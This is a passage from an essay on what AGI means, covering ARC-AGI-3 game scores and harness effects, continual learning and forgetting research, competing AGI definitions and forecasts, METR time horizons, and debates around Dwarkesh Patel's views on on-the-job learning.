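with limited extra credit for beating the median. Later levels carry more weight. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, and the median person needs 20 moves for each. A model takes 20 moves on levels 1 and 2, 25 on level 3 and 40 on level 4, and it never finishes level 5. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.64, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is

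(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 39%

The score counts only moves, so a model can take any amount of time to think between them. This makes it a rough practical version of Chollet's measure of learning efficiency, which also leaves out how much computation is used.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that completes only the first level of a five-level game, at human efficiency, gets 6.7% for that game. A model would average 0.50% if it did this in about one game out of 13 and scored zero in the rest.

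The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% on another that let it use OpenAI's memory features.

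Recordings of the games show some of how Astra did it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a shorthand for each game to keep track of objects, rules and unfinished plans. In one game, with mechanisms that change length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan to lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour-10 one back to 2 and then shorten the colour-8 one to 1. Earlier models had also taken notes, but Astra's were more precise and packed in more information.

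In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added one for the combat rules and another for moving patrols. It wrote a further program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this trial shows what the model and its software can do together and isn't a fair comparison with people.

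### What the model remembers between moves

Much of the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI investigated this in July because it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking that had led to them.

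The harness also deleted the oldest text once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen took about 4,100 characters, so the record held only about the last 40 screens, while the longest levels take a good player 50 moves or more.

OpenAI turned on two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old text instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The new score doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Opus 5, although some coverage compared the two, because Opus 5 scored its 30.2% on the private games, which are harder.

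The foundation had good reason to be wary of custom harnesses. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness's designers had supplied strategies that suited some games, so a high score partly measured the designers' intelligence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied to OpenAI that harnesses containing knowledge of the test are off limits, while general settings available to every customer are fair.

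ARC Prize now publishes results for both kinds of setup. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and each model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory tools, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. Astra's scores and total costs on the semi-private games, which are used to test commercial models, were as follows.

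| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning usually helps a great deal on the Standard harness but makes little difference with the Provider Adapter, where Astra scores 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. So the gap between the harnesses seems to depend mainly on what the model can retain, and much less on how long it reasons about each move.

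The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under that setup. But people remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions the human testers had. The memory features are also part of the product customers use, and OpenAI didn't build them for these games.

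### How people did

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two people beat each game, usually out of about ten who tried. The testers were members of the public in San Francisco who had one attempt at each game. On the 25 public games, they made 342 attempts and won 145, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game beat it, but only two out of 14 beat one of the hardest.

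The baseline for each level is the median for only the people who completed it, so a typical tester would score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the completion rates suggest it is about right. The private games are harder for people too, so Astra's 62.7% on the semi-private set probably beats the average tester even without the extra memory features.

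With those features and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won. Instead, the best models tend either not to understand a game or, once they do, to play it about as efficiently as a person.

People are much cheaper, however. The semi-private set has 55 games, so Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each win. It also calculates that the energy a human brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Comparing that figure with Astra's exaggerates the gap, because Astra's is a company's retail price and the brain's covers only energy.

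### Practice on similar games

The ARC-AGI-3 format has been public since March 2026, so companies have had time to train their models on similar games. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have done this with Opus 5, though nothing shows that Anthropic used the test games themselves. Some evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on that genre of game, but his test can't show what Anthropic did.

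The same question applies to later results. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several more models with nearly perfect scores. ARC-AGI-2, in the table below, is the harder of the foundation's two earlier sets of static puzzles.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
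| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |

The harness makes too large a difference for these scores to be read as progress from Astra's 62.7%. Models with similar scores on the static puzzles can differ widely on the games. Inkling 2 Small solves four-fifths of the puzzles but almost none of the games, while Gemini 4 Argon scores less than ten points higher on the puzzles and is close to perfect on the games. Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on the puzzles in July but only 30.2% on the games.

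Perhaps a model can learn by trial and error only if certain abilities are strong enough, as ARC Prize's observation about understanding a game suggests. Alternatively, the largest companies may have trained their best models on similar games but not their cheaper ones, or differences in memory settings may explain much of the gap. The scores fit all of these explanations. A new private test with a different format would help distinguish them, especially if its makers ran it before anyone could prepare.

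A model that had practised on thousands of invented games would still have to work out the rules of each private game, as an experienced gamer does, so its result would still have some value. But Chollet's measure would count the practice as prior knowledge, and success would be weaker evidence of how the model would cope with an unfamiliar filter plant.

ARC Prize also cautions that the games are small and predictable, and that each has a fixed goal. Problems outside a test are rarely like this. A kiln, for example, doesn't always respond the same way to the same setting, and a factory manager has to decide what counts as success. The foundation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained this after Astra's result, although it called the result a major milestone.

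### Learning that lasts beyond a session

The games are also short. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the median winning attempt by a person took about eight minutes. A new employee at the plant would take weeks to learn the job and would then be expected to remember it for years.

The tests did not require Astra to change permanently. Its notes, retained reasoning and summaries are all context, which a company can save as text and supply again later. Agno, a company that makes software for building AI agents, tried passing notes from one model to another. With notes written by GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash improved from 37.33% to 96.42% on the public games. A second run with notes reached 88.78%, while Claude Opus 5 got only 59.13% with the same kind of help. These are Agno's own results, and the notes were about the same games the second model played. The results show that one model can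 pass on what it has learned as text, but not that the notes would help with a new game.

Notes suit these games because a few lines of shorthand can hold all the rules. A job produces far more to remember. A plant controller that wrote 2,000 words of notes per shift, three shifts a day, would fill a 750,000-word context in about four months. It would then have to summarise or search the notes, and either method can miss a detail that nobody knew would matter. Some skills are also hard to put into words. An experienced operator may be able to tell from the sound of a fan that a kiln needs attention, but not write instructions that would let a beginner do the same.

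The alternative is to update the model's parameters, but new training can overwrite old knowledge, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lin and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* by teaching a language model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions. When they updated all the model's parameters, its score fell by 89%. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, the score fell by 71%. Their method changes only the few memory slots that the model uses much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. With this method, the score fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

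That is a big improvement, but an 11% loss would be serious if it happened again with every new batch of facts. The kind of training also matters. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that models forget less when they learn by reinforcement, trying things and getting feedback on the results, than when they learn to copy worked examples. They suggest this is because reinforcement favours solutions close to what the model already does. Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old training examples in with the new ones, but they then have to store the old data and pay to use it again.

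These experiments used fairly small models and were much shorter than a career. They show that lasting learning is possible in principle, but that it is still difficult to teach a model something new without damaging what it already knows. In practice, companies mostly give a deployed model better notes and save lasting changes for the next version, so the company does part of the learning, as with the thousand-job machine.

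Some broader tests of general intelligence score memory separately. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and vision, drawn from a long-established psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide this weakness by using a very large context.

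The GPT-5 result is more than a year old, and newer models would surely do better on several of the ten abilities. But the total score can hide a serious gap. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term storage would score 90%, yet it would forget each day's work overnight. In a job, that could matter more than moderate weakness in several areas, because the system couldn't build on what it had learned the day before.

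Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also treats learning and memory as separate abilities, but it compares a system's score on each ability with the range of human scores instead of adding the system's scores together. It lists learning among the abilities that existing tests cover worst. The resulting profile is harder to summarize than a single percentage, but it would show a buyer where a system is likely to fail.

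### Claims that AGI has arrived

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and journal on the subject, points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both lead companies that gain when people believe AI is advancing quickly, which is a reason to ask them for specific criteria.

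The society checked Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed and found that many had never been tried on it. The society also notes that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The available results are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on some of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves using a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves typed commands. The society doesn't count OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem as something Astra can do, because it came from another, more capable model.

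In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. Their standard is breadth across many domains with enough depth in each, and they point out that people aren't perfect or universal either. Agüera y Arcas requires only breadth. Both views are reasonable if "general" mainly means broad. Neither depends on how efficiently a system learns or whether it remembers anything afterwards, so the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores makes little difference to them.

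Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such claims, disputes that Astra is AGI. In his reply to Huang, he cited ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. According to the AGI Society, the two men agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. Others include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Hardly anyone could do eight of the ten, so a system could fail this test and still be more broadly capable than most people. The test is still useful because Marcus and Brundage wrote down the tasks in advance, which makes it harder for either side to change the standard later.

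| Who | What AGI requires | Do or learn | Has AGI arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Brockman | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth, with enough depth in each domain | Do | Yes, before Astra |
| Agüera y Arcas | Breadth | Do | Yes, with language models |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's range and level of ability | Both | Not with GPT-5 |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten difficult tasks | Mostly do | No, according to Marcus |
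| ARC Prize | Gaining any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Learn | Not claimed |

Most of these people could agree about everything Astra has done and still give different answers. Astra's results bear most directly on ARC Prize's definition, and by that standard it has shown that it can gain some new skills at least as efficiently as people. But "any skill a person can" includes trades that take years to learn, and a game that lasts a few minutes can't show whether a system would keep improving at such a trade.

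## What the choice of definition does to forecasts

Disagreements about what counts as AGI also affect forecasts of when it will arrive. Published median dates run from 2028 to 2116. Part of that spread comes from different views about the technology, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different things.

### What each forecast requires

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, hosts two of the most quoted forecasting questions on AGI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass four tests: a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation; interpreting ambiguous pronouns in a set of sentences; the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam; and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Only the game tests learning, because the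 system has to learn it from the screen in less than 100 hours of play, whereas it could pass the other tests with skills from its training.

At the end of August 2025 the median forecast was 19 April 2027. By 26 July 2026 it was 23 August 2028, so it moved sixteen months later during eleven months of rapid progress. The tests may be the reason, because someone has to put one system through all four, and AI companies have little to gain from doing so now.

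The harder question concerns the "first general AI system". Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which repeats the Metaculus criteria. A single unified system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, with judges who try their best to expose it. It must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page gives a median forecast of September 2032. In July the median was October 2032.

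The criteria in Metaculus' strong AGI question nearly all test existing skill. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the worry that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, could meet them. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, though only seven had taken part.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers about two other milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when they can do the same for every occupation. The median dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, even though occupations consist of tasks and full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

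The framing probably explains much of that 69-year gap. Researchers in the occupations group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. That would have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. Neither milestone requires a general system, because a large enough collection of narrow machines would meet either one.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a demanding definition, under which an AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that was 80%. The experts' answers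 therefore suggest roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so they would put the chance at 50% only for a later date.

Two other milestones require much less. Legg's "minimal" AGI only has to do many of the cognitive tasks that people can do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an automated coder, an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Programming is only one domain, but the group cares about it because it expects an automated coder to speed up progress in the others.

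Only one of the forecasts here is mainly about learning. Patel (2025) offered an even bet that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person does. An *AI 2027* author replied with 2028 for the same ability and about early 2028 for a "superhuman coder". That term is an earlier name for much the same milestone as the automated coder.

| Milestone | Do or learn | Date | When forecast |
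|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Mostly do, with one test of learning | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | Do | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Do | 2047 | 2023 |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Do | 2116 | 2023 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute experts) | Do | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
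| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Do | As early as 2028 | December 2025 |
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027* author) | Do, in one domain | About early 2028 | Mid-2025 |
| On-the-job learner (Patel) | Learn | 2032 | June 2025 |

### Ten domains and the slowest one

Forecasters who agree on how likely AI is to master each ability by a given date can still give very different dates for AGI. Suppose a definition requires mastery of ten domains, and AI has a 90% chance of mastering each one by some date. If the domains are independent, the chance that AI has mastered all ten by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If progress in all of them comes from the same source, so that AI tends to master all of them or none, the chance is close to 90%.

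The choice of definition affects forecast dates just as much. Suppose that for each domain, the chance that AI has not mastered it halves every three years. The median wait for any one domain is then three years, but the median wait for AGI depends on how many domains the definition requires.

| The definition requires | Median wait if domains are independent | Median wait if they move together |
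|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 4 months | 3 years |
| At least eight of the ten | 6 years | 3 years |
| All ten | 12 years | 3 years |

Real abilities fall between these extremes. AI scores in different subjects rise together on standard tests, but driving and computer use have lagged behind mathematics and programming.

If a definition requires mastery of every domain, one much slower domain can hold down the forecast even when progress across domains is correlated. If AI has a 90% chance of mastering each of nine domains by a given date and a 30% chance of mastering the tenth, the chance of mastering all ten is about 12% if the domains are independent, and it can't exceed 30% however correlated they are. On the harder Metaculus question, the slowest domain could easily be assembling the model car. An AI that had transformed medicine and law would still not count if no robot could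 put the kit together.

Using a late AGI date as reassurance is risky, because the forecaster may only have thought of one occupation that is hard to automate. Someone who expects full automation in 2116 could consistently expect AI to take over most office work by 2035.

### One arrival date or a series of them

If AGI means a finished mind that can already do every job, forecasters will naturally ask for a single arrival date. That is the date when the system gains the last ability it lacked, and from then on only its price and how quickly companies adopt it limit what it does.

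If AGI is a general learner, at least two dates matter for each job: when the system becomes able to learn the job and when it has learned it. The time between them depends on the available data, the speed of feedback and how long practice takes. Suppose a learner needs 200 rounds of trial and feedback to get good at anything. In programming, where automated tests might return a result in a minute, it needs less than three and a half hours. At the filter plant, where each firing takes a day, it needs nearly seven months. In setting hiring policy, where each policy takes a year to show results, it needs 200 years.

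Simulations, old records and many copies working at once could shorten these times. Two hundred copies could try 200 hiring policies in the same year, but that helps less if each attempt has to build on the one before. The limits on replacing experiments with reasoning apply here too.

There may be no final date at all. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed defend a "big world hypothesis". They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. They have an interest in this because they founded a company to build agents that learn this way, but the conclusion is plausible for any job whose customers, tools or rules keep changing.

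Progress with a general learner could still be sudden. Many domains might require the same missing ability, and once developers supplied it, the system could start learning in all of them at once. It would learn jobs with fast feedback and plenty of records within days or weeks. Developers could also copy a trained system, so each copy would not have to learn the job from scratch as a human apprentice does.

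In his reply to Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, roughly estimates that the human brain does about 3 × 10²³ basic calculations in a lifetime, and that AI companies will soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 lifetimes' worth, to train one model. If a method learned as efficiently as the best people with a similar amount of computing, existing hardware could produce vastly superhuman systems almost immediately. Greenblatt therefore expects that AI will probably automate AI research before it matches the best people's learning efficiency, and that any earlier match would have to use more computing per example. The size of the jump in capability depends on how suddenly the efficiency arrives and how much computing it takes.

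### What time horizons measure

Much of the evidence for early dates comes from METR's time horizons. To estimate a model's horizon, METR measures how long people take to do a set of tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's figures from January 2026 give GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It then measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes models as improving faster than the measurements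 can keep up.

The trend makes forecasts for the late 2020s easy to understand. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a working month of 167 hours in about 14 months and a working year of 2,000 hours in about 28, in the summer of 2028. But this extrapolates from mostly software tasks and assumes that year-long tasks differ from shorter ones only in length.

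METR's human comparison also leaves out much of what people learn on the job. The people it times are skilled but usually new to the project. In its original 2025 study, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. If that range held more widely, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take an experienced team member about one to three hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon might match a skilled contractor's first two days of work but still be far behind a colleague who has worked there for years.

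A long task requires some learning along the way, and the time horizon includes that, but it doesn't measure whether the model retains what it learned. METR starts each attempt afresh, so a model that succeeds half the time on its first attempt should also succeed about half the time on its hundredth. A person who started at 50% would expect to have improved by then.

It is also unclear how well the trend carries over to ordinary work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* limits its claim to software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check. This condition matters because a system that can check its work can correct its own mistakes. In many jobs, nobody knows for months whether a decision was right. Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. He says the best attempts to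 measure it are still rather odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

### Patel's argument for a delay

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, formed his view partly by trying to get language models to do his own office work. He spent over 100 hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten, and his main complaint was that they stayed at five because he couldn't train them as he would a new employee.

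Patel compares this with teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes better instructions for the next, who has to play from those instructions alone. Nobody learns the instrument this way, however good the instructions become. Patel found that a model could pick up his preferences while they worked but lost them when the session ended. Summaries helped only a little. For example, a coding assistant would undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

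Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more data on particular tasks. Models could do many parts of a job but couldn't replace the worker. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same odds that it would learn at work as humans do by 2032. He also thought the yearly chance of reaching AGI would fall after 2030, since companies can't keep quadrupling the computing power used for training every year.

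Greenblatt agreed about the value of learning on the job and had a similar date in mind, but he disputed the diagnosis. In his view, people at work learn mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but these are differences of degree, and they are shrinking. He thought that ordinary fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, would probably solve the problems with Patel's podcast tasks if someone turned it into a convenient product. In software, he said, models usually failed for other reasons, such as getting confused.

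The *AI 2027* author gave a different reason for expecting an earlier date. If AI takes over the programming at AI companies, research will speed up, and an advance that seems due in 2032 could arrive in 2028. On this account, continual learning would begin as clumsy extra training every week, then every day, until a more elegant method replaced it. This reply depends heavily on AI systems being able to invent human-like learning without having it themselves.

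Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds that implausible. He also argues that companies' spending reveals what they expect. They pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial spreadsheet, which would be pointless if a model could soon pick up such skills by itself. His best example is a biologist whose work included deciding whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks the researcher missed the difficulty: a job contains hundreds of such tasks, and each laboratory prepares its slides differently.

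In a hypothetical case, if training a model for one laboratory's slides costs $50,000 and saves a $50-an-hour worker one hour a week, the training takes 19 years to pay for itself. If 1,000 laboratories prepare slides the same way and split the cost, each pays $50 and recovers it in a week. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for work that differs between employers.

Patel's inference from company spending is weaker because, as he acknowledges, it makes sense to teach common tools once instead of separately to every copy. One of his readers suggests that practice in enough different environments might teach a model how to learn. The reader proposes a good test, which is to check whether models with more of this practice pick up new tasks faster without further training. If they don't, Patel's interpretation gains support.

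Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a different answer when he spoke to Patel (2026) in February. He thinks broad training and in-context learning together may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". A new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read it at the start of a session. Amodei compares a million tokens (words and word fragments) to days or weeks of human learning. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code already contains so much of what a worker needs to know.

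Some of Patel's own later figures support Amodei's view. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so a new video editor would take in about two million words, or under three million tokens. That is only a few times the context Amodei mentioned. The estimate leaves out everything the editor sees on the screen, and a model may use a very long context poorly. Still, the amount of text in six months of experience seems a smaller obstacle than recognising which parts of it matter.

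Amodei guessed that it would take one to three years to get an AI that Patel would like as much as a human editor with six months' experience. He also thought there was a good chance that continual learning itself would be solved within a year or two. In December, Patel had thought that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, with useful but imperfect versions before then. His experience of in-context learning shaped that expectation. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that it worked, and developers have been improving it ever since.

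By June 2026 Patel was putting more weight on how much data models need. A person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, which is between 50,000 and about a million times as many. Larger models use data better, but he doesn't think size can close the gap. The 2022 Chinchilla study of language models found that prediction error follows a formula of roughly this form:

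error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E, A and B are constants. If the model is infinitely large, the middle term vanishes. For a developer who had split computing optimally between size and data, the last term can then grow by a factor of about 1.8 without raising the total error, which cuts the data needed by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), or between eight and nine. Patel puts the reduction at about tenfold, which is tiny compared with the gap he describes.

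One of Patel's readers objects that people would do very badly at predicting the next word, so prediction error is an odd basis for comparing people with machines. Another points out that a small fall in prediction error might let a model learn a useful task much faster. Both objections are reasons to doubt the exact ratio, but they don't explain why an already trained model still seems to need so many expert examples of each new kind of office work.

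In the same essay, however, Patel concedes that inefficient learning can be profitable, because a company can train a model on a common task at enormous expense and spread the cost over billions of sessions. This is a substantial change of emphasis from June 2025, and recent revenue supports it. Patel had expected AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue alone was running at more than $65 billion a year. The lack of continual learning has clearly not prevented a large economic effect. But $65 billion is only about 0.13% of the roughly $50 trillion that Patel says employers pay in wages worldwide, so his narrower claim, that models can't yet replace most employees, remains open.

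### Pooling what many copies learn

Patel's doubts about the near term come with a dramatic expectation for later. In his November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, Patel suggested that a system could become superintelligent without improving its own code. The argument has four steps:

1. A copy of the system can learn a job from experience about as well as a person can.
2. Companies put copies to work throughout the economy.
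3. The developer combines what all the copies learn in a single model.
4. That model can do every job, which no human being can, so it is in effect a superintelligence.

Sutskever thought deploying such a system widely could bring very rapid economic growth, though he was less sure how rapid. He pointed out that the world is big, that parts of it move at different speeds, and that regulation might hold such systems back in some countries.

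The first step assumes the ability Patel considers missing, and current methods for teaching a model something lasting still make it forget some of what it knew. Even if developers fix this, Greenblatt notes that efficient learning might take a lot of computing, which would limit how many copies could learn at once. If the copies are good and cheap, deployment should follow fairly easily, though law and custom will keep some jobs for people.

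Combining what the copies learn is harder than copying a file, because two copies that start out identical and then learn different jobs will have changed many of the same parameters in different ways. Patel reports a more practical suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents send their experience back to a central model that learns from all of it in batches. This resembles how companies train models now, so it doesn't need an unknown technique for merging the copies. But it does need access to the agents' experience, and the owner of a filter plant might have good reason to stop its firing schedule from reaching a rival through a shared model.

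Patel's two arguments are also in tension. He thinks continual learning matters so much because jobs depend on knowledge particular to one company, team or laboratory, but that knowledge is the least useful to copies working elsewhere. If an editor mostly learns what one podcast host likes, a million editors will give the central model a million sets of preferences and comparatively little general skill. Pooling works best for widely useful lessons that are hard to learn in one place.

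Suppose, for example, that a dangerous kiln fault occurs once in 100,000 years of operation. A thousand copies, each running one kiln, would see it about once a century, while a million would see it about ten times a year. No human operator could build up that experience, and a warning from one copy would benefit every plant.

For more common lessons, Patel himself expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants might learn a lot, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth perhaps nothing new. He suspects that the benefit follows a power law. If errors fell in proportion to the number of copies raised to the power −0.3, for instance, a thousand times as many copies would cut errors by a factor of about eight, which is still valuable. A reader of Patel's essay replies that jobs such as AI research have so many rare problems that even the billionth copy would find something important.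 Both could be right, since the benefit of more copies may differ between jobs.

The final step, from breadth to superintelligence, is too quick. A model that did every job as well as an average worker would have a range no person has, and it might make connections that separate specialists miss. But a superintelligence must far exceed the best people, so pooling experience would produce one only if it made the model much better than the best surgeon at surgery and the best engineer at engineering. That seems likely in fields with many similar cases, but more experience of routine work may not help much in fields where the best people are good because of a few original ideas.

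Pooled learning also can't become arbitrarily fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that when each round of improvement speeds up the next, growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. In pooled learning, each round includes doing the work, seeing the result and retraining the model. Faster computers shorten the retraining, but a building still takes months to put up and a patient still takes weeks to recover. Change could still be very fast within this limit, because Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at any date.

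Patel doesn't expect the first company with continual learning to get far ahead of its rivals. He thinks early versions will be weak, and that competitors will see from their behaviour how they work and catch up. That forecast is less secure if copies of the AI learn AI research along with everything else, since a company could then use what they had learned to improve the learning method itself.

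## What the distinction changes in arguments about risk

No machine can do everything, and some critics conclude from this that fears of superintelligence are misplaced. Steven Pinker argues this in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks people picture intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency" that can solve any problem, so they imagine AGI as all-knowing and all-powerful. He sees intelligence instead as a collection of gadgets for particular jobs, each requiring its own knowledge, which a real system has to acquire one domain at a time.

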